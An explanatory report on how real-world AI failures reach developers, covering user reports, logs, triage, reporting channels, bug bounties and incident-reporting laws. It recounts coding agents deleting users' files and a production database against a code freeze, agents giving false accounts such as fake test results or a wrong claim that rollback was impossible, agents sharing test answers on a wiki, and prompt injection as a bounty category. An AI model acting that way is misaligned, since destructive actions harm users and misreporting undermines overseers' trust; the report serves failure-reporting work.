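# Getting real-world AI model failures back to developers: user reports, interaction logs and severity ranking

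## What a failure report is and what it must contain

A failure report is a message in which a person says that an AI system got something wrong. The failure may be an output, such as a false answer, or an action, such as a deleted file. Either counts as a failure if it is wrong, harmful or not what the user needed, whatever the cause. Some failures appear only after release, when people use the model for tasks and on machines that the company's testers didn't think of. A company that can fix these failures can learn of them from user reports and from interaction logs, which are stored records of what the user typed and what the system answered and did.

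Often one company, the developer, trains a model and another, the deployer, builds a product on it. The user may know only of the deployer.

### From the user's screen to a repair

Coding agents make good examples because their failures leave traces on disk. A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands on the user's computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of such agents misusing files. In one report, a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to remove a folder only if it was empty. The folder contained files that had no duplicates, but the agent ran `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking.

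For a deletion like that to end in a repair, people have to do nine things:

1. Notice: the user finds that the files have gone.
2. Report: the user tells somebody outside their own circle.
3. Receive: the message reaches a person or program at a company that can act on it.
4. Merge: staff put it with other reports of the same underlying failure (a failure cluster), so that ten messages about one fault do not look like ten faults.
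5. Check: someone establishes whether the deletion happened as described, and why.
6. Rate: someone judges how bad the consequences are.
7. Fix: engineers change the model, the product around it or the servers.
8. Test: engineers confirm that the failure has stopped, and keep the test (a regression test) in case it returns.
9. Reply: the company tells the person who reported the failure what it did.

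Triage means sorting reports by type, credibility and urgency. It consists mostly of merging, checking and rating them.

Public records cover much of this process for a larger deletion in July 2026. The investor Matt Shumer posted that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had "accidentally deleted almost ALL of my Mac's files". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the model was working on a cleanup task in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A sub-agent mistook the value of `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, and began to delete that folder. The database's editors merged four news articles into this one incident and gave another user's deleted production database a separate entry.

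Six days after the deletion, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, replied publicly with a diagnosis, which Willison (2026) reproduces. According to Sottiaux, the users had given Codex full access to their machines with no sandbox (a barrier that limits which files a command can reach) and no automatic review. The model then tried to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary folder and deleted the real one by mistake. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* lists planned repairs, including a changed developer message (standing instructions to the model), safer permission settings and extra safeguards. In August, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a second-hand account, reported that the patch was in place. The diagnosis is OpenAI's own and covers only what "most commonly" happened, so some deletions may have had another cause.

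Shumer's post had 4.5 million views, an audience few users can count on. MIT researcher Shayne Longpre complains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) that people either email the developer privately about flaws or post them on social media, and that neither ensures that the flaws get fixed.

### What a developer needs in order to act

An engineer who opens a report has to reproduce the failure or, if that is impossible, reconstruct it. Both require the full transcript, the model and product version, the settings, the tools and system prompt in use, what the user wanted, and what harm followed.

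The transcript has to include the chat, the commands the agent ran and their output. Among 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found 38 in which the model ignored an instruction and 28 in which the software had dropped the instruction while shortening a long session. These failures look identical on the user's screen, and only the transcript shows which one happened. A better model might fix the first problem but not the second, because it cannot follow an instruction that is missing from its input. In another report, an agent deleted all of a user's files in the home directory, and the logs did not contain the exact command.

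A model's name is less informative than users tend to think. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts, nine of them at AI developers, for *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common AI flaw report form. Developers stressed that they need to know the model, its version and how the user accessed it (through a website, a programming interface or a third party's product). They also need the user's location, because laws differ by location. Most existing forms collect only the model name, or leave the other details to an open text box.

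Settings mattered a great deal in the July deletions, when the model had full access and no sandbox. If a report leaves out those facts, the model seems to wipe disks for no reason, and an engineer who tries to reproduce the failure with the sandbox on might see nothing. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or deployer places ahead of the conversation, can matter as much. OpenAI has said that system prompts urging the model to be especially persistent make this behaviour worse, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Someone using a deployer's product usually cannot see that prompt, so the deployer has to add it to the report.

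Whether an event is a failure depends on what the user wanted. The same `rm -rf` would have been correct if the user had asked to delete the folder regardless of its contents. Knowing the user's intent also helps developers find a fix. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (the developer's published account of how it tested the model), OpenAI noted that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made. OpenAI therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone, and built a new test for destructive actions. A report containing only "It deleted my work" would not have provided enough detail to design that training and test.

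A report should describe the harm separately, because "deleted my files" can mean either a recoverable or a permanent loss. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user got the data back, recovery was easy in 31 percent and took substantial effort in 29 percent. In the other 40 percent, some or all of the loss was permanent. A report should also make clear whether any harm has happened yet. Longpre and colleagues distinguish an incident, which is a harmful event, from a hazard, which is a set of conditions that may lead to one.

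The familiar kinds of report do very differently on this list:

| What the developer needs | Thumbs-down | Social media post | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Only if the product saves it with the click | A screenshot at best, as a rule | Attached, or traceable through a session number |
| Model and product version | Only if the product saves them | Often just the model's name | Separate fields for each |
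| Settings | Only if the product saves them | Seldom | Yes, if the form asks |
| Tools and system prompt | Only if the product saves them | Seldom | Partly; the deployer may have to add them |
| What the user wanted | No | Usually | Yes |
| Harm that followed | No | Yes, often in the first line | Yes |

The OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* shows the problem with free-form accounts. The user lost "tens of projects" and noticed that Codex had jumped up one level and deleted every folder whose name began with 0. This suggests that a name pattern was applied in the wrong place, but the post gives no version, settings or command with which to test the idea. By contrast, lasertiger's report on OpenAI's public issue tracker, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, gives the request and the harm in its title, and the form's fields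 record the tool version (0.166.0), subscription, model, operating system and terminal.

A thumbs-down is more useful than it looks, because software can fill in the technical half of a report. In October 2025, after complaints that Codex was getting worse, OpenAI rebuilt the tool's feedback command so that users picked a category and could add text. Tibo (2025) writes in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that engineers could then trace a problem conversation to the exact hardware that had run it, and that the team began triaging more than 100 issues a day. But software can't reliably fill in what the person was trying to do or what harm the failure caused them.

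All of these are explicit feedback, meaning judgements that a user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback is a sign that someone else infers from a user's behaviour, such as rephrasing the same request three times. Corrections typed into the chat are a borderline case. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes them as explicit. But a user who types "no, the other folder" is addressing the model, and the company won't learn of it unless someone searches the logs, so for failure reporting it makes more sense to count corrections as implicit. Explicit feedback is scarce, and it can also contain very little information. *Feedback by Design* quotes "The flow is not natural" and "wrong" as typical examples.

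### Why a crash is easier to report

When an ordinary program crashes, the computer usually records an error code and the point where the program stopped, and many programs offer to send both to the developer. But when an agent deletes the wrong folder, the command itself is valid, so the computer records no error. Among the reports that showed how the agent reacted, Zhong and colleagues found that it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent and gave a false account, such as fake test results, in 11 percent.

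This makes the agent's own explanation weak evidence. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, which sells a software-building tool, deleted a production database despite a "code freeze", an order to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data by hand. If he had copied the agent's claim into a failure report, the report would have overstated the harm.

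Outputs also vary from one run to the next, so a developer can repeat the request, see nothing wrong and close the report. The Codex investigation found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. If the rate were 0.25 percent and sessions were independent, an engineer who ran 100 fresh sessions would have a 22 percent chance of seeing the bug at least once (1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰), and would need about 1,200 sessions for a 95 percent chance. A transcript may make the search much shorter, because the engineer can restart from the point where things went wrong.

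Some users do not know that anything is wrong. People often ask a model because they cannot check the answer themselves. Sharma and colleagues, who interviewed 16 regular users of chat assistants, list verifiability among four barriers to good feedback. Even deleted code can go unnoticed if the error messages disappear too. In the file-misuse reports where the user's awareness was known, 83 percent of users noticed the harm at once. That figure is almost certainly too high for failures in general, because it comes from published reports, which seldom cover failures that nobody notices.

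Finally, the user cannot tell where the fault lies. Zhong and colleagues traced causes to the model in 168 of their 290 reports, to the harness (the program that carries out the model's commands) in 218, and to users' review of the agent's requests for approval in 105. The counts overlap, averaging about 1.7 causes per report, and are somewhat rough because an AI agent proposed the labels for 190 of the reports before the researchers reviewed them. Servers can also be at fault. When users complained that Codex had got worse, Tibo's team found no single large cause, but several problems that users could not have told apart: the model sometimes deleted and re-created a file when an edit failed, a product feature hurt accuracy by summarising long sessions repeatedly, and some older hardware performed slightly worse.

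### Rare failures, and which to repair first

OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. A failure that affects one in 100,000 of them each week affects 12,000 people. Suppose each user sends 20 requests a week and each affected user sees the failure once. The failure then occurs in one of every two million requests, and a pre-release test of 100,000 typical requests would have about a 5 percent chance of triggering it.

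The failure's prevalence is one in two million, meaning the share of all interactions in which it occurs, whether or not anyone reports it. Complaint counts and post views don't measure prevalence. Severity is how bad a single occurrence is, regardless of how often the failure happens. The language-switching bug was mostly a nuisance but affected up to one session in 400, while OpenAI spoke of only "a handful" of reports of deletions that could empty a home folder. Credibility is how likely it is that the failure happened as described, and a log containing the command raises it more than an angry tone does. Priority, the failure's place in the order of work, depends on severity, prevalence, credibility and the cost of the repair. A company that sets priority by only one of these will make predictable mistakes, such as working on whatever gets the most attention.

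### Precision, recall and agreement

No staff could read billions of conversations, so companies need programs to search them and need to know how far to trust the results. Suppose the logs hold 200 conversations in which an agent deleted a file it should have kept. A search program flags 100 conversations, and 80 of those are real cases. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are real cases, here 80 out of 100, or 0.8. Recall is the share of real cases that the program flagged, here 80 out of 200, or 0.4. Precision is easy to measure because someone can read the 100 flagged conversations. Recall is harder because someone has to estimate the total number of real cases by reading conversations that the program did not flag.

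Inter-rater agreement is how far independent raters give the same label, after correcting for chance. Suppose two people sort 100 reports into severe and minor. Each calls 10 severe, but they pick the same report only four times, so they agree on a quarter of the 16 reports that at least one of them called severe. They also agree that the other 84 are minor, which makes 88 agreements in all. Two people who each labelled 10 reports severe at random would still agree on 82 on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be: (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

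## The channels that carry failures to developers today

A user whose coding agent has emptied the wrong folder can press a thumbs-down button, write to customer support, post on a public forum or report the failure to a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Each route carries different data to different people, and several reach only people who cannot change the model.

### Rating buttons and support tickets

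Any user of a chat product can rate an answer. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for training*, when a user gives a thumbs up or down, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years, along with the model settings and the user's custom styles and preferences. An engineer could reconstruct many failures from that. The stored copy leaves out raw content from connectors, the links that let Claude read outside sources such as Google Drive. If Claude misreads a contract in someone's Drive, Anthropic gets the wrong summary but not the contract, unless the user also copied the text into the chat. Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it, which protects the user but presumably also prevents whoever reads the complaint from asking what the user wanted.

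OpenAI may train on the whole conversation attached to a rating even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. This gives people a reason not to rate conversations about an illness or their employer's code. Training on a conversation also doesn't require anyone to diagnose the failure in it, so a thumbs-down may slightly change the next model without any engineer finding out, for example, that folders are disappearing.

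Feedback commands inside a product, such as the one in Codex, can be more useful than ratings because they attach the user's own words to the session. A support ticket contains only what the customer thinks to include, but unlike a rating, it usually gets a reply. Support staff mainly try to fix the problem for that customer, who cannot see whether they also told the engineers.

OpenAI has a separate "Report Content" form for outputs that break its policies. Longpre and colleagues compared it with 11 other reporting forms and proposals, checking them between July 2025 and January 2026. The form has six to nine required fields and doesn't allow anonymous reports. OpenAI has no process for sharing the reports with other affected companies.

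### Business customers and deployers

By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or its API, the interface through which a deployer's software calls the model. A business can choose to share more. If it enables feedback sharing, its staff see a thumbs-down button in the Playground, a web page where programmers try out models. Clicking the button lets them send OpenAI the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

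The deployer's own customers never see the Playground. If a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy, the shopper complains to the shop. The shop has the system prompt and the logs, so it could write a good report, but it has little reason to, because adding a line to its own prompt is usually quicker than persuading another company to change a model. If ten deployers each see the same failure five times and only patch their prompts, the model developer receives no reports of a failure that happened 50 times.

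Large customers often have an account manager at the developer, and this is probably the best channel for getting an answer. The customer can attach its own logs, and the developer wants the customer to renew its contract. These exchanges are private, so other customers with the same problem learn nothing from them.

### Public trackers and models that nobody hosts

Anyone with a free account can usually post on a public issue tracker. The model's engineers may answer, other users can add details, and the reporter can see whether anyone has closed the issue. Trackers matter most for open models, which people can download and run on their own computers, because a thumbs-down in a home-built chat window doesn't reach the model's developer.

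Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, examined what people report on these trackers. They collected all 5,302 issues posted before 23 April 2025 in the official repositories of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families of open models. Searching for words such as "error", "crash" and "slow" narrowed these to 2,176. Two researchers read the titles and descriptions and removed feature requests, usage questions and linked duplicates, which left 1,180. A closer reading of logs and discussions confirmed 705 failures. Two people then labelled each failure independently, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was above 0.92.

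| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Environment: libraries, drivers, hardware | 320 | 45% |
| User's settings or misuse of the programming interface | 181 | 26% |
| Bugs in the model's code or the software around it | 101 | 14% |
| Damaged files and problems with number formats | 83 | 12% |
| Unknown | 20 | 3% |

The first two rows make up 71 percent. The most common specific cause, with 151 cases, was a software library incompatible with the rest of the setup. One user's model ran six to seven times slower inside a packaged environment than outside it because of a single faulty library. Crashes made up 431 of the 705 failures, but the pattern also holds for the 239 in which the program ran but produced the wrong output. Mismatched software caused 67 of those and bad settings caused 63, compared with 41 caused by bugs in the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units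 a model processes.

The sample favours installation problems, so it does not show that most AI failures are of this kind. The 14 keywords favour crashes, and a post titled "The model invented a court case" contains none of them. People who post in a code repository are also mostly trying to get code to run. Yu and colleagues argue that their results should largely carry over to closed models because these share the same architectures and much of the same software. This may be true for the engineers who host those models, but ChatGPT users do not install the software themselves. The mix of failures is also changing as models mature. Wrong output accounted for 21 percent of failures in the original Qwen and 40 percent in Qwen2.5.

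When people run models themselves, no company holds the logs, so nobody can work out how common a failure is. The fault is often in a library that a third group maintains, in which case a post on the model's tracker reaches the wrong team. The user has to diagnose the failure, but in the study's 20 unexplained cases, the report and the discussion below it usually lacked the information needed to find a cause. A report about a self-hosted model should therefore include the prompt, the library versions, the graphics driver, the hardware and the model's compression format.

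Repairs are voluntary too. Meta now offers Llama in packages with tested dependencies, and in late 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1-Terminus to address problems its community had reported, such as unintended mixing of languages. Neither company can update copies already downloaded.

### Bug bounties

Security bounties cover vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses an attacker could exploit. OpenAI takes these reports through Bugcrowd and Anthropic through HackerOne, two companies that host such programmes, while Google runs its own. The forms are short, with four required fields at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and eight or nine at Google. Only Anthropic's accepts anonymous reports. Reporters can expect a verdict, because someone has to decide whether the report is valid and, if there is a reward, whether to pay it.

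Most of the failures that ordinary users meet fall outside these programmes. A false answer does not count as a vulnerability, and neither does an agent deleting a folder when no attacker is involved. Even for attacks, the rules are complicated. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and it directs reports of content violations elsewhere.

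In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may cause harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers apply to take part. OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams sort the submissions and can move them between the two programmes. One category is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and a user's agent follows them. Another category includes any other "potentially harmful action" by an agent, if the report shows plausible and material harm. The July deletions might have qualified in that category.

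OpenAI accepts a report of a prompt injection only if the injection works at least half the time. This rule saves the triage team from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that matter. If an injection works on one agent in ten and the attacker puts it on a page that 1,000 agents read, about 100 agents will follow it. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules), although it runs private bounties on particular topics such as biological risk.

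### Incident databases and complaints to authorities

Incident databases collect and publish accounts of harm from many companies' systems. The AI Incident Database, which recorded the July deletion, relies on news coverage, so a failure usually has to reach a journalist first. People can submit reports anonymously through its form. Volunteers, researchers and policymakers can use the entries, but Longpre and colleagues found no process for passing reports to the companies concerned, so a developer learns of an entry only if its staff check the database.

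Reliance on news also skews the record. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that incident databases built from news reports over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and miss harm that builds up slowly. Entries also vary greatly in how many cases they represent. When they searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 12 matching entries for 2025. Six described individual people, three described safety tests and three were composite accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. They estimated that the 12 entries represented about 10,000 to 110,000 harmful cases.

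Other databases have different formats. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, has a form with 53 fields. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, designed its incident form for organisations reporting attacks and requires 18 to 20 fields. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has published a reporting framework that some governments use internally, but the public cannot submit reports through it.

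In the United States, a consumer can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general. The Commission uses complaints to find patterns and open investigations, but does not settle individual cases. A complaint can therefore put pressure on a company without giving its engineers enough detail to reproduce the failure. Forms designed for scams and billing disputes are unlikely to have a field for the model version.

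### Legal duties to report

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers and deployers must report serious incidents to national authorities. They usually have 15 days after learning of an incident, but only 10 if someone has died and two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Mengesha and colleagues note that deployers have no such duty for these models, that nobody has to combine or publish the reports, and that the legal definition of "serious incident" leaves out many harms that most people would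 call serious.

Two American states have narrower laws. California's SB 53 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, gives them 72 hours. Both laws cover only a handful of companies and only extreme events (catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model), so losing every file on a Mac would almost certainly not count.

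Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones as of May 2026. More general laws can apply, however. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days.

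The public has a limited role in reporting failures to government authorities. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers. In the EU, anyone can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the AI Act, but a model can fail badly without its provider breaking the law.

Under these duties, companies report to governments, but a company cannot report an incident it has not heard about. Other parts of EU law may matter more for getting failures to developers. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar provision. Both call for collecting and analysing data from inside and outside the company, but don't specify how to analyse it.

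The channels compare roughly as follows:

| Channel | Who can use it | What travels with the report | Who reads it | What the reporter hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating button | Any user of the product | The conversation, sometimes settings | Mostly software, sometimes staff | Usually nothing |
| In-product command | Users of that tool | Category, comment, session data | Product engineers | Usually nothing |
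| Support ticket | Customers | What the customer attaches | Support staff | A reply, seldom about a repair |
| Public tracker or forum | Anyone with an account | What the user posts | Engineers and other users | Public replies, if any |
| Account manager | Large business customers | Logs the customer shares | Account manager, then engineers | A personal answer |
| Deployer | Users of its product | What the deployer forwards | Deployer's staff | Depends on the deployer |
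| Security bounty | Researchers who accept the rules | Evidence and steps to reproduce | Security team or hosting platform | A verdict, perhaps payment |
| Safety bounty | Researchers who apply | The same, plus evidence of harm | Safety and security teams | A verdict, perhaps payment |
| Incident database | Anyone | Usually news coverage | Editors, then the public | A published entry, if accepted |
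| Authority | Anyone, for complaints | A written account | Officials | Often only an acknowledgement |

### People who are not customers

An agent can also cause trouble for people who have never used it. In one case, thousands of AI agents, which researchers believe were OpenAI's, used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. After Reuters reported this, volunteers used their own agent to search other sites for the odd names the original agents gave themselves and the phrases they repeated. The volunteers say they have traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Nobody has independently confirmed much of this.

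Someone who runs such a wiki can see the posts but has no transcript, session number or thumbs-down button. They may not know whom to complain to, since the volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company. If the owner guesses the right developer, the available forms are poorly suited to the problem. OpenAI's safety bounty specifically lists agents that misbehave at scale on OpenAI's own website. Misbehavior on other people's websites would have to be reported under the general category for harmful actions, and the owner would need to show material harm. OpenAI also takes reports of security incidents, but a few dozen strange posts on a school wiki may not look like one.

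The developer's own logs hold the evidence that would show who was responsible. A workable channel would let outsiders submit what they have (the web address, the times, the text of the posts and the visitors' network addresses) and leave the company to match it against its logs. When Axios wrote about the search, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki and had promised a framework for disclosing similar events.

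### A standard report and a centre to route it

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors from 24 organisations proposed a fuller system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted to bring AI closer to software security, where outsiders routinely report flaws and companies have settled ways of handling them. Longpre and one of the co-authors, Appel, summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

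It starts with a standard flaw report, which records:

- the system involved and the time of the event
- a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it
- the policy that the behaviour violates
- tags that help the recipient decide how urgent it is
- for flaws in a model's output, how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts

The frequency is the least familiar item for people used to ordinary bug reports, and it is useful because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary from run to run. Suppose a researcher asks a model about a drug dose 20 times and gets a dangerous answer six times. The observed rate is 30 percent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be between about 15 and 52 percent. That is still far more informative than a screenshot of one bad answer. An engineer who runs the same prompt 20 times after a fix and sees no dangerous answers has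 good reason to think something has changed.

According to Stanford HAI, researchers would follow rules of engagement that require them to avoid harming users, protect people's privacy and report their findings responsibly. In return, companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who keep to the rules, a protection known as a safe harbour. This protection matters because a company's terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and a researcher who sends a model 1,000 test prompts could be doing either.

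Under the plan, each developer would also run a disclosure programme. It should let researchers stay anonymous and still answer questions while the company reproduces and fixes the flaw, which a plain email address doesn't allow. The programme should cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security.

The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would take one report of a flaw and pass it to the developers, the companies that build on their models, the sites that host model files and, where relevant, government agencies. Many flaws are transferable, meaning that a prompt or attack that works on one company's model also works on others. At present, the person who finds such a flaw has to identify every affected company and fill in a different form for each. The centre would tell the public after a delay, but the length of that delay would be difficult to set. Publishing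 as soon as the first developer has a fix would let attackers use the report against the others, while waiting for the slowest would leave users exposed to a flaw they know nothing about.

The plan suits researchers better than ordinary users. A user whose files disappeared once cannot give a failure rate and would be unwise to try to reproduce the event. They could fill in the time, the system and a description of what happened, and the company would have to find the rest in its logs.

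### What companies have adopted since

Legal protection for researchers has improved a little. In January 2026, HackerOne published a voluntary safe harbour for good-faith AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over such research and to support the researcher if somebody else does, as reported in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Anthropic's disclosure policy asks researchers not to tell third parties about a vulnerability without notice, although it accepts their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Read strictly, the request for notice could cause trouble for someone who finds a transferable flaw and reports it to five companies at once, or to a coordination centre of the kind the 2025 plan describes.

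OpenAI's safety bounty widens the scope somewhat, but it is still much narrower than the proposal because it excludes jailbreaks and most content policy violations.

Longpre and colleagues have built a working version of the standard form, a reporting system called FLARE-AI. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions come next. If the third answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to specialised authorities, because even sending such material as evidence can be a crime. Otherwise the form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, including an optional session number that a developer could use to find the log. The finished report is a machine-readable file, and the reporter chooses who receives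 it. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, partly because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July 2026. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports directly, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the design, which is a weaker commitment than accepting the reports.

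Nobody has set up the coordination centre as proposed, but the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University already does part of the job. It has long passed reports of software vulnerabilities between researchers and companies, and FLARE-AI connects to its reporting platform. *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the centre's experts will review incoming reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give a flaw an entry in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. This should work well for flaws such as a prompt injection that affects several products. It is less clear what the centre would do about a model that gives dangerous medical advice, since that isn't a security hole and a software patch can't reliably remove it.

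So far, the evidence for FLARE-AI is about usability. Security researchers used the form to report real flaws they had found earlier, and the designers clarified confusing terms and added missing answer options that came up. Longpre and colleagues leave measuring its effect on the number of reports and the speed of triage to future work.

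## Why most failures never arrive and why the reports that do are slow to act on

A form like FLARE-AI's can only improve the reports that people decide to write, and most users who encounter a failure don't report it. Even when a fault affects many people at once and some complain, their accounts can be so vague or contradictory that engineers need weeks to find the cause.

### How rarely users press the button

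*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured how often Google's engineers rated answers from Cider Chat, an AI coding assistant built into their code editor. The study randomly sampled 372 users who had made more than 10 requests between 10 March and 11 May 2025. These engineers sent the assistant about 36,000 messages in about 6,300 conversations. They rated about 200 answers (0.6 percent), spread over about 120 conversations (2 percent).

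These professionals were using a tool made by their own employer, so they probably had more reason than most people to help improve it. In UXBench, a user experience benchmark, only 0.16 percent of sessions received a dislike.

Engineers who skip the button may still give implicit feedback in their next message, such as "No! You forgot to handle the null case". Nam and colleagues searched for it in three steps:

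1. They set aside the first message of each conversation, because it cannot be a reaction to an answer.
2. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, place every other message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive.
3. When the model called a message negative, they had it remove any pasted error messages, which it tended to mistake for anger, and score only what the engineer had written.

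The method works only on conversations with more than one message, which made up 67 percent of the total. It rated most messages neutral, about 7 percent of all messages negative and 1 percent positive. It therefore found a signal in roughly 8 percent of messages, about 13 times as many as the buttons did.

To check the labels, two of the researchers independently judged 50 messages from each category, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. The program's label matched their final judgement for 85 percent of the messages it labelled negative, 75 percent of those it labelled neutral and 69 percent of those it labelled positive, or 75 percent overall. A team that reads only the negative messages will therefore waste little time on false alarms, but it may miss a lot. If a quarter of the roughly 27,000 neutral labels are wrong, over 6,000 messages labelled neutral express some feeling, about twice as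 many as the program flagged. A sample of 50 is too small to make that estimate precise.

The method also measures how users feel about an answer, and users can misjudge whether it is correct. Nam and colleagues point out that an engineer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

### What people do instead of reporting

The interviews in *Feedback by Design* help explain why most failures go unreported. Sharma and colleagues spoke to 11 people who used chat assistants for complex work and five, including schoolteachers and retired people, who mostly used them for simpler tasks such as general questions. When an answer was bad, people usually repeated or rephrased the request first. If that failed, they started a new chat, tried another company's model or did the work themselves. One gave up if the assistant got basic things wrong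 more than twice, and another after 15 to 20 minutes.

The developer learns nothing directly from any of these reactions. Starting a new chat also makes the failure harder to find, because the old conversation stops just as it would if the user had got what they wanted.

Sharma and colleagues group the obstacles into four barriers:

- Common ground: the assistant loses track of the goal, and the user leaves rather than explain it again.
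- Verifiability: checking the answer takes too much work, so the user glances at it and moves on.
- Communication: the user knows that something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the assistant doesn't ask.
- Informativeness: the user types something like "try again", which doesn't say what to change.

The interviews concern feedback that people give to the assistant in the chat, not reports to a company. But someone who can't explain to a chatbot what is wrong with a paragraph will probably also struggle to explain it on a report form. Such feedback is uncommon even in the chat. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis that found it in fewer than 4 percent of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations.

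They then tested whether a different interface would help. Twenty people each wrote one text with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, a similar chat page, spending at least 20 minutes on each. FeedbackGPT also let them highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, undo a step, or open a panel where the model generated clarifying questions. The researchers coded every message in which a participant tried to correct or guide the model.

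| Users' feedback | With ChatGPT | With FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Says specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Is clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

The difference in clear wording could easily be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. Some of the extra length may be quoted text, because FeedbackGPT sends the highlighted passage to the model with the comment. Participants were hardly more satisfied with the results, and nine of the 20 felt they still had the burden of giving the right feedback.

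The most useful idea here for failure reports is to let people point at the problem. A thumbs-down button could let the user mark the wrong sentence, then ask one question about it. The experiment doesn't show that this would produce more reports, since the participants had already volunteered to spend an hour giving feedback. They were also writing about their own experiences and could judge much of the text themselves, while someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction often can't judge the answer.

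### Who reports and who stays silent

To report a failure, a person has to notice it, know that a channel exists, be able to describe what happened and think reporting it is worth the time. Several of the five inexperienced users in Sharma and colleagues' interviews said either that they hadn't known they could give feedback or that ChatGPT had never prompted them for it. The experienced users knew they could, but often found it quicker to fix the work themselves.

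Differences in reporting rates distort what the developer sees. Suppose a failure affects 1,000 programmers and 9,000 other people. If 2 percent of the programmers and 0.1 percent of the others report it, the developer receives 20 reports from programmers and nine from everybody else. Programmers are a tenth of the people affected but write more than two thirds of the reports, so the failure looks like a coding problem. A developer that knew both reporting rates could correct for this by dividing each count by its rate (20 ÷ 0.02 = 1,000 and 9 ÷ 0.001 = 9,000), but it usually doesn't know them and can't work them out from the reports alone.

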